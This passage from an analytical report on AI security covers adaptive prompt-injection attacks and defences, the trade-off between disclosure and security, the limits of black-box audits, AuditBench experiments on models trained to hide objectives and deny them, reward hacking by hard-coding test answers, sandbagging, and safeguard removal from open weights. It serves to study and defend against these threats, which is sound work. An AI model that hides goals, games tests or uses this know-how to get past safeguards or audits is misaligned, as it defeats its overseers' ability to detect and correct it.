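MELON provides the most direct measurement of how much secrecy helps. Its defense runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a hidden dummy task the second time. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction behind it probably came from a document and not from the user. Automated attacks on a version of Llama succeeded 76% of the time when designed without explicit knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time when designed with full knowledge of how it worked. Secrecy therefore gave some useful protection, stopping about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but most attacks still got through.

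These rates overstate what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets and feedback from the defended system to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The competition tested the same defence, MELON, against participants who did not know which defences were in place. In the one MELON scenario, the share of successful submissions fell for five of six models, including a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defence that fails against determined attackers can therefore still discourage casual ones.

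*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The size of the gap depends on the attacker's skill and effort, but both studies found that static tests overestimate how well defences work.

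Some later work makes more careful claims. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also reports a test with an adaptive attack tool, which made no progress in most cases, but does not count this as evidence of robustness. That is the right decision, because an adaptive tool can fail either because the defence is strong or because the tool searches poorly for attacks.

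A defence outside the model may do better. The test that extracted secrets from three commercial models also ran an adaptive attacker against nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that didn't break used ordinary program code to check each reply before sending it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but a different attacking program might still succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a stricter protocol for testing rules that block an assistant's actions. It applies Kerckhoffs's standard to language models by assuming that the attacker knows the rules.

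### Does it help to know that a model is defended?

None of these tests isolates the effect of disclosure. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) try to isolate it in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* by studying a very small disclosure, whether an image classifier has any defence against adversarial examples. The attacker can't query the target and has one try at a transfer attack, using a surrogate that can be defended or undefended.

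They ran nine attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. The table gives the average share of pictures the targets got wrong across the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with moderate robustness.

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
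| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers do better when the surrogate matches the target, especially with the best attacks. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the most damaging attack added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate when the surrogate was undefended and 17.19 when it was defended. The most damaging attack with a defended surrogate was VNI-FGSM, which added only 3.40 points with an undefended one. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look considerably safer than they were.

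How well the surrogate resists attack seems to matter little. The attacker gains from knowing that the target has a defence, even without knowing how strong the defence is.

### The game between attacker and defender

Fenaux and colleagues then treat the choice of models as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or undefended target and the attacker chooses a surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate, including the mistakes it would make without an attack. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet.

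| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and gets 36.41. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model, against which the defended surrogate gets only 34.84. If the defender does this too often, the attacker will switch to an undefended surrogate, which gets 58.16 against an undefended model.

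Let p be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The best p makes the attacker's two options equally good:

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

This gives p = 6.40/29.72 = 21.53%, and the attacker's payoff is 36.07 with either surrogate. At this point, called a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time at this equilibrium.

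To model disclosure, the study lets the attacker see the defender's choice before moving. The defender must then commit to one kind of model and does better with a defended one, which gives the attacker a result of 36.41%. Disclosure has apparently raised the attacker's result by 0.34 percentage points, or 17 pictures in 5,000.

The study repeats this for each of nine attacks on two image datasets. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and did not hurt the defender in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the defender's loss from disclosure was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security.

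### Publishing the odds

The numbers don't support that conclusion as it stands, because the comparison changes both disclosure and randomisation. Only the secretive defender is allowed to randomise. The study states this plainly but attributes the whole difference in results to disclosure.

Suppose the defender announces that it will use an undefended model for 21.53% of pictures and makes a fresh random choice for each one. An attacker who knows this and uses an undefended surrogate expects

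0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07

With a defended surrogate, the attacker also expects 36.07. Publishing the odds has cost nothing.

| Defender's policy | What the attacker knows | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defended | The policy | 36.41 |
| 21.53% undefended | The odds | 36.07 |
| 21.53% undefended | The odds and each choice in advance | 41.09 |

This holds for every zero-sum game with a finite number of options. The defender picks the odds that limit the damage from the attacker's best response, so the attacker gains nothing by learning the odds. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle because the defender only has to hide each draw, which works like a key in that it is easy to replace and past draws don't help predict the next.

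The study's result does apply to a company that runs one fixed model and says which kind it is. Such a company could avoid the small disadvantage by randomising between defended and undefended models, but this carries a risk that isn't included in the study's game, which allows only one attempt per picture. If an attacker can submit the same picture ten times, there is a 91% chance that at least one attempt will reach the undefended model. A company that can't limit repeated attempts may be safer with a fixed defended model, even if everyone knows about it.

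Secrecy helps more against attackers who guess wrong about whether a model is defended. An attacker who uses an undefended surrogate against a defended ImageNet model gets 30.01 instead of 36.41. On CIFAR-10, the same attack gets 15.68 instead of 29.47. These differences are much larger than any harm from disclosure in the game, but they last only while attackers keep making the mistake. An attacker can reasonably assume that a company with something to protect has defended its model. If the system allows two attempts, the attacker can try both the defended and undefended surrogates.

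### How far the image results carry over

The percentages from image classifiers shouldn't be applied to language models. Commercial language models usually have several layers of protection, so they can't be described simply as defended or undefended. Attackers can also open an account, watch how the product responds and revise their prompts. The closest parallel to the one-attempt game is an attacker who emails someone else's AI assistant and never sees the reply, but even that attacker can often practice on the same product first.

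Keeping the weights secret probably protects a language model from manipulation less than it protects an image classifier. The best attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which are computed from the weights, but Nasr and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable, partly because text can't change by tiny amounts. People are still better at manipulating language models than automated methods are. On a subset of the prompt-injection scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them without seeing any weights. Better algorithms could make the weights more useful for attacking language models.

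The lesson about testing carries over well from images to language models, since researchers found the same failure in both fields seven years apart. The argument about publishing the odds doesn't depend on images, but it assumes a zero-sum game. Real deployments fit that assumption only roughly, because a language model that refuses an honest request harms its owner without helping any attacker.

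### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some design details are more useful to keep secret than others, and some can be kept secret for longer. Nobody has measured how long most of them stay secret, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Detail | How much secrecy helps | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, signing keys, fresh random draws | A great deal | Until a leak, after which the owner replaces them |
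| Weights | A great deal against copying and gradient attacks, less against prompt injection | Until a theft, which the owner can't reverse |
| Training data | A great deal for the people in it, less against attackers who can find similar data | Until someone leaks it or the model reproduces it |
| Filter thresholds and signs of abuse that a provider looks for | Moderately, because attackers can adjust to them | Until attackers work them out by probing; the provider can then change them |
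| How a defence works | Somewhat: 76% of attacks succeeded instead of 95% for MELON | Not long if attackers can query the system freely |
| Architecture and training method | A little | Until an employee leaves or someone queries the model methodically |
| Whether the model has a defence | At most about one percentage point in the image game, more against attackers who guess wrong | Attackers can assume that it has one |

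A provider can publish some details of a defence and keep others secret. For example, it can publish how its spam filter works, so that outsiders can look for flaws, but keep the current threshold private. If spammers discover the threshold, the provider can change it within minutes, whereas replacing a filter whose whole method has failed may take months.

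## What can defenders not assess when they cannot see the design?

Secrecy about a model's design also affects people who depend on the model. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a hosted language model to summarise letters from family doctors, so that its consultants know which patients to see first. The hospital has black-box access, so it can send any letter and read the summary. Before it signs the contract, its security team must assess the risk of each kind of attack.

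### The hospital's risk assessment

The team can run some test for every threat, but each test leaves a question that only the provider can answer.

| Threat | What the hospital can test | What it can't find out from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Whether the model misbehaves on letters the team thinks of | Where the data came from and how the provider filtered it |
| Attacks prepared on a surrogate | Whether published attacks on well-known models work | Which base model the provider started from |
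| Prompt injection | Whether instructions hidden in sample letters change the summary | Which defences exist and how anyone tested them |
| Leaks of patients' data | Whether the model repeats passages from earlier letters | Whether the provider keeps the letters or trains on them |
| Changes after the assessment | Whether today's answers resemble last month's | Whether the provider changed the weights, the instructions or only the hardware |

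Without knowing where the training data came from, the team can't judge who had a chance to poison it. Testing the system with letters is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with an unusual trigger, and backdoor scanners need the model's weights.

The team can ask the model which base model it was built on, but the provider can instruct it to give any name. If researchers publish an attack on a popular open-weight model next year, the hospital won't know whether its product shares the weakness unless it tries the attack on it.

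Defences are just as hard to judge. Suppose the team hides instructions in 200 test letters and the model follows none of them. The model may have ignored the instructions, or a filter may have removed them before the letters reached the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* notes that an auditor with black-box access can't study such filters separately from the rest of the system. This matters to the hospital because an attacker can reword a request until it passes a filter. If the team knew about the filter, it could ask the provider to switch it off and then test the model alone.

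Evidence of how organisations deal with these gaps is limited. For the 2024 UK risk assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had 17 organisations invited to interviews, and five companies and two academics took part. Apart from standard products such as Microsoft's Copilot, only one of the companies, a large bank, had deployed an AI system. The bank listed the "black box" effect among its AI risks and planned to write minimum security standards into its contracts so that it could take legal action after a breach. Such a clause may help the bank recover its losses, but it provides no evidence beforehand that a supplier's model is safe.

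A pension investor and a healthcare and insurance company were talking to start-ups that sell protection for AI systems. Both knew they couldn't judge whether the products worked, so they asked academics for help. The study covered five clients of one accountancy firm, which can't represent British business, and the interviews are more than two years old. But each organisation had at least 1,000 employees, and several interviewees were heads of security, so a smaller hospital is unlikely to find it easier to judge these products.

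### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors need to see much more than a customer does. It adds a level to the usual scale of access, *de facto white-box access*, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, transfer attacks |
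| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use the probabilities to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, without a copy | Gradient attacks, fine-tuning, study of the model's internals |
| White-box | The weights | The same tests, on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Checks for poisoned data, tests aimed at likely weak points |

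Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore learn what it could do for someone who stole it or got past its restrictions, which matters even to customers who will never see the weights. White-box access also lets an auditor alter the numbers inside the network instead of the input. This makes some failures easier to find because the network represents ideas more abstractly in its inner layers than in its input text.

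Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. For example, if the hospital's auditor learned that the provider had tested its defences only on letters written in English, the auditor could start with letters in Polish. The auditor could also use the training data to trace a failure to its source, which is impossible through querying alone.

Even specialist evaluators rarely get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes anything beyond black-box access as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Evaluators also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

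Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, and grey-box access and substantial information for a model that is much more capable than the last. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for when a release decision depends on the result, or when technical safeguards can protect the developer's secrets.

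Developers have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators this access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Carlini and colleagues showed with OpenAI's models that token probabilities can expose a model's width. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry one company's ideas to another.

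Other industries have solved similar problems. Nuclear inspectors examine facilities on site, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules with legal penalties. An AI developer could host auditors in a secure room. It could also give them a mock model and mock data for writing tests, then run those tests on the real system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* adds that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a good reply to the objection about leaked ideas but a weaker one to the worry about filters, because every extra person who knows the filters' weaknesses adds some risk.

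As a subscriber, the hospital can't demand any of this, but it can read an auditor's report. The report is useful only if it states what access the auditor had. A finding of "no serious weaknesses" is much weaker evidence if the auditor queried the model for three days than if they examined its weights for a month.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose the hospital's team sends 3,000 ordinary letters and finds no dangerous mistake in any summary. If one letter in 1,000 caused such a mistake, the chance of seeing at least one would be

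1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

The team can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, as long as future letters resemble the test letters. This is useful evidence about accidents but not about attacks, because an attacker chooses letters deliberately and needs only one that works. The error rate on ordinary letters is almost no guide to whether such a letter exists.

The team can do better by attacking the model itself, but then the value of a clean result depends on how good its attacks are. Suppose the team starts out thinking there is an even chance that the product has a serious weakness, and its tests would find that weakness 20% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a weakness falls only to

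(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

If a team thinks a product has a 50% chance of containing a particular weakness, and tests that would detect it 90% of the time find nothing, that chance falls to about 9%. But the team can't learn the detection rate by testing a product whose weaknesses it doesn't know. Measuring the rate requires running the same tests on models with known flaws.

White-box tests can improve a defender's assessment even if real attackers will have only black-box access. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares attacks on a model's inputs with attacks that alter its weights or internal calculations. Models that failed against some of the internal attacks also tended to fail against input attacks that the evaluators had held back. An auditor with the weights can therefore estimate a model's resistance to untried attacks.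 This is a correlation, so a model that withstands the internal attacks could still fail against a new kind of input.

### The case for testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the best case for black-box tests, arguing mainly that only the finished model shows how the system behaves. Two developers can train on the same data and get models that differ in accuracy, fairness and resistance to attack, because the result also depends on the architecture, the training method and the random starting weights. Knowing only the training method or only the architecture isn't enough to tell how the model will behave either. If the provider showed the hospital all the training data, the hospital would learn a lot about possible problems but little about what the model does with a letter.

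Black-box tests also have practical advantages. An auditor can repeat them every month at low cost and use them to test situations that haven't happened yet. The same test works on products with different designs, so the hospital could compare three suppliers with one set of letters. Suppliers also reveal few trade secrets.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* acknowledges that black-box tests can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors will often need further information. It therefore disagrees less with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* than the two titles suggest. The first paper treats black-box access as the minimum, and the second argues that this minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit, so both can be right.

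The papers differ over how far to trust the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the hospital uses the same system that the auditor tested, and a provider can change a hosted model at any time. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

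Its most useful suggestion is to treat an audit as a statistical test, in which a presumption stands until the evidence defeats it. If the hospital presumes that the model is safe, a failed search for attacks leaves that presumption in place. If the hospital instead presumes that the model is unsafe, the provider has to supply evidence that it is safe, some of which will have to come from inside the company. The provider should bear the burden of proof for a product that influences which patients doctors see first.

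### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well auditors perform by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, and four teams investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

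This experiment shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but it is weak evidence about how much access they need. Even if the team that failed had the least access, that could easily be a coincidence. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Teams also differ in skill, and all four studied the same model. The same people can't repeat the experiment because they now know the answer.

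Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of flattering the user. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

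| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor chose | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing internal calculations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

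The three best tools used many varied prompts written by another model. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat.

In this experiment, the white-box tools helped less than a better way of asking questions, and the results show that an unhelpful tool can distract the agent from a line of enquiry that would have worked. White-box access may still be useful, since an auditor who holds the weights can also use every black-box method.

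The hospital should also be careful with the word "black-box", which can cover more access than an ordinary chat window gives. A chat window doesn't let a customer write the first words of the model's answer or have the model write the user's next message. Without these options, the hospital is closer to the 35.5% in the top row than to the 58.0%. A provider could give evaluators both options without revealing any weights, so this is one of the easiest ways to improve their access.

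Even 58% may be optimistic for a real audit, because a human reader would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. Success rates also varied widely between models. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A competent saboteur would presumably try to produce a model of this kind.

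*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) reports a similar result with different secrets. One model had learned a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. Black-box methods worked best in every setting, and these mainly involved choosing the first words of the model's answer. White-box methods also helped, but less.

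Black-box methods don't always perform best. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another experiment from 2025 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests of their abilities. This makes sense, because an auditor who sees only a poor answer can't easily tell whether the model could have given a better one.

### What interpretability adds

Even if the provider gave the hospital the weights, the data and every internal report, the hospital could not fully assess the model, because nobody can yet understand most of what a large network computes. Researchers have worked out in detail how networks do some simple tasks, but extending this analysis to whole models remains an open problem. For some simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find.

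Interpretability tools give partial views. The *logit lens* converts the numbers in a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. When Cywiński and colleagues asked their model about the user's gender, it replied that it had no such information, but the logit lens showed words connected with women. They chose that example for its clarity, so typical results are harder to read. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the numbers in a layer into many features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable idea.

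These tools are most useful for suggesting what to investigate. One set of models in *AuditBench* had a hidden bias against laws that regulate AI. With ordinary chat, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in eight, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But with a black-box tool, the agent found the bias in 15 attempts.

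An auditor may also fail to understand what a tool has found. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, a good clue, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Tools can also create false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the internal calculations of models to make the models more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

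Whether white-box tools help depends on how the developer trained the model, too. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. All of these models acquired their flaws through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops over a whole training run. The agent was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same clues.

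Interpretability can provide evidence that queries can't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters conservative and liberal users by agreeing with their politics. Queries can only produce examples of the model's behavior. Showing that nothing in the model's internal calculations distinguishes the two groups would be much better evidence that the model can't treat them differently. Current tools rarely support such a strong conclusion, because they may miss a distinction that the model does make.

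For now, a buyer should treat interpretability as an extra source of leads for security testing. A provider that offers an interpretability report as proof of safety is claiming more than these experiments support.

### Has the model changed since the last test?

Suppose the hospital completes its assessment in March. By June the provider may have trained the model further, rewritten its standing instructions, stored its weights with less precision to save money, or moved it to new hardware. The product's name and price can stay the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that changes meant only to cut costs may make a model less safe.

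Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed a cheap way to detect such changes when an API returns token probabilities (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so they average over repeated requests.

Suppose two tokens had average log-probabilities of −1.20 and −2.50 in March, and −1.60 and −2.10 in June. Each moved by 0.40, so the average difference is 0.40. To see whether this could be chance, the tester repeatedly mixes the March and June readings, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the difference. If almost none of the random splits gives a difference as large as 0.40, the tester concludes that the system has changed.

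This method could detect a single step of further training when the researchers altered models themselves. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving it a multiple-choice test. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per model per year. At that rate, a model would have about a 58% chance of changing at least once between two annual assessments.

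That average won't fit every provider. The researchers found no changes in 19 models hosted by OpenAI. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published weights to stay fixed. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

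The hospital may not be able to use this method. Only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned token probabilities. When providers withhold these probabilities, they protect their designs but make it harder for customers to notice changes.

Customers who get only text can still compare its style. *You've Changed* (2025) measures features such as the number of words in an answer and the share of long words, and tests whether their distribution has shifted. This can separate different models, but a shift doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model, because honest providers also adjust settings that affect style. A provider that wants to cheat can make the shift smaller by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

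*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method meant to distinguish the two cases. A change of settings shifts all the answers somewhat, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The company reports few false alarms. To judge how likely an answer is, the hospital would presumably need a trusted copy of the advertised model, which it won't have if the weights are secret.

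All these methods can detect a change but can't identify it. Chauvin and colleagues' method, for example, can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The hospital would have to repeat its safety tests after every alarm or ask the provider, which may not answer.

### Was it an attack or an ordinary mistake?

A consultant notices that the summary of a letter omits the patient's chest pain. Language models make such mistakes even when nobody has interfered with them, so the omission alone doesn't show that the system has been tampered with. The hospital has to work out which of several possible causes is responsible, and the provider holds the evidence needed to check some of them.

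| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Similar mistakes at a low rate in unremarkable letters | The hospital |
| Instructions hidden in the letter | The mistake disappears when the team removes one passage | The hospital, if it kept the exact text |
| Update to the model | Mistakes become common on one date, and the old version doesn't make them | The provider |
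| Tampering with the standing instructions | A record of who changed them and when | The provider |
| Backdoor | The same phrase causes mistakes in unrelated letters, and the weights or training data contain traces of it | The hospital for the phrase, the provider for the traces |

The hospital can begin by running the letter through the model again. Suppose the summary omits the chest pain in 38 of 100 runs, but in only 1 of 100 after the team deletes the letter's last paragraph. That paragraph is then almost certainly responsible, and the team can read it to see whether it contains instructions to a machine or is merely confusing. The hospital can do this only if it kept the letter exactly as the model received it, including any invisible text.

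The rerun also works only if the model has not changed. If the provider has updated it since the mistake, the omission may disappear for reasons unrelated to the letter. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after its developer has replaced it, so that they can repeat their tests. A hospital investigating an incident needs the same access.

Defenders can't settle some questions without the provider's records. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A user who saw only Grok's answers couldn't have told whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake. Evidence of stolen data may also be in the provider's systems, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration.

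None of the companies in the UK interviews had a plan for responding to cyber attacks on AI systems. A useful plan would start before the purchase, when the hospital could require the provider to announce changes to the model and its instructions, keep the previous version available for a few months, and save records of any tools the model uses. The hospital could then investigate most incidents without seeing the weights. If it suspected a backdoor, it would still need the provider or an auditor to examine the weights.

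## Do published weights make a model easier to defend or to attack?

The hospital could avoid depending on a provider's answers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Its security team could then examine the weights, keep patients' letters in the building, and decide when to change versions, but attackers could download the same weights.

### Weights, data and training code

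A developer can publish the parts of a model separately, and each part allows different checks. People often call any downloadable model "open source", whichever parts are published.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Run the model, scan it for backdoors, train it further |
| Training data | Search for poisoned documents, trace a failure to its source |
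| Training code and records | Check how the developer filtered the data and trained the model |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most leading open models are released without their training data or training code. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, but not the data used to train them.

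Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, checked the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten developers for information about selecting training data for safety. The documentation for four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, contained none. Qwen3's had one to three sentences and gpt-oss's had a paragraph. The developers may have done more than they reported, but even a paragraph of description doesn't let the hospital search the training data for poisoned documents.

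Openness about data can help attackers too, since they can test planted comments against published filters such as Dolma 3's.

### What attackers gain

Published weights let an attacker experiment on a private copy of a model without alerting the provider, as experiments on a hosted model might. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets the model to follow a hidden instruction. If the provider closes the attacker's account after 500 attempts, the attacker has about a 5% chance of finding one that works. With 50,000 attempts on a private copy, the chance is over 99%. The attacker can then try the successful version on a product that uses the same weights, though the product's filters may stop it.

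The weights also provide exact gradients, which so far help more against image classifiers than against language models.

Published weights most clearly help attackers by letting them remove safeguards. Anyone running the model can leave out the filters the developer supplied with it, and further training can stop it from refusing harmful requests. Some developers use training methods meant to resist this, but according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, researchers have undone the effects of such methods with fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but that in other researchers' tests the best methods last only several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

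Most people lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Thousands of text models altered in this way are already available.

Hosted models have a similar weakness if the provider lets customers fine-tune them, and researchers have removed safeguards this way too. The provider can at least inspect the training examples and close the customer's account.

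The most durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because a few examples can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But results vary, and one version did little for gpt-oss. A user can also give the model the missing material to read. Filtering out hacking knowledge is harder still, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

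### How well attacks carry over to closed models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open models as surrogates to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Measured success rates for this approach vary widely.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested slightly altered images meant to make an AI assistant ignore a price limit. Images prepared on a single open model worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 13–16% of cases. Using two open models raised the success rate to 41%, but using four raised it only to 45%, probably because they all process images with variants of CLIP, a published model, so an attack on what two of them share already covers most of the others. In a preliminary test on other image-processing models, success fell from 82% to between 39% and 52%. A company that builds a closed product from published components is therefore more exposed than one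 that doesn't.

For text, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that its transfer attacks bypassed GPT-4.1's restrictions in up to 47% of cases and GPT-5's in up to 19%, where the earlier methods in the comparison never succeeded.

Open models seem to be poor surrogates for the best-defended targets. In the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time, though they succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. An attacker might therefore do better to practise on a robust closed model, for which they need only an account. But the participants worked without any weights, so these figures don't measure how much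 exact gradients would help.

All the closed models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that publishing a model's weights can expose other companies' products to attack, but they are weak evidence of how much it exposes the closed models of late 2026.

### Why nobody can patch a downloaded copy centrally

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers, which changed the model for everyone using it there. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

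Many users don't have the original weights file. For example, a hospital might run a version of a published model that a software company has fine-tuned to summarise medical letters.

1. The original developer learns of a flaw and publishes new weights.
2. The software company has to notice, repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, and test the result.
3. The hospital has to install the new version and repeat its own tests.

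If the company skips its step, the hospital keeps the flaw and may never hear about it. The original developer can't warn the hospital, because it doesn't know the hospital uses a version of its model. Researchers are working on ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, which would help trace affected copies. But Casper and colleagues calculate that tracing how the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and these methods can't yet handle models made by merging several others.

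Whether releasing corrected weights helps depends on who the flaw harms. A hospital that runs a model wants a version that resists prompt injection, so it has a reason to update. Someone who downloaded a model to get help with a crime has no reason to install a version that refuses. Corrected weights can therefore protect the people who run a model, if they hear about the update, but can't protect others from them.

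Honest users also benefit because published weights cannot be recalled. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts Anthropic's hosted model Mythos, which was unavailable for a time in June 2026, with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which nobody can switch off once people have downloaded it. SecureWorld regards this permanence as a danger, but a hospital that relies on a model every day might see it as a reason to choose one with published weights.

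### What defenders gain

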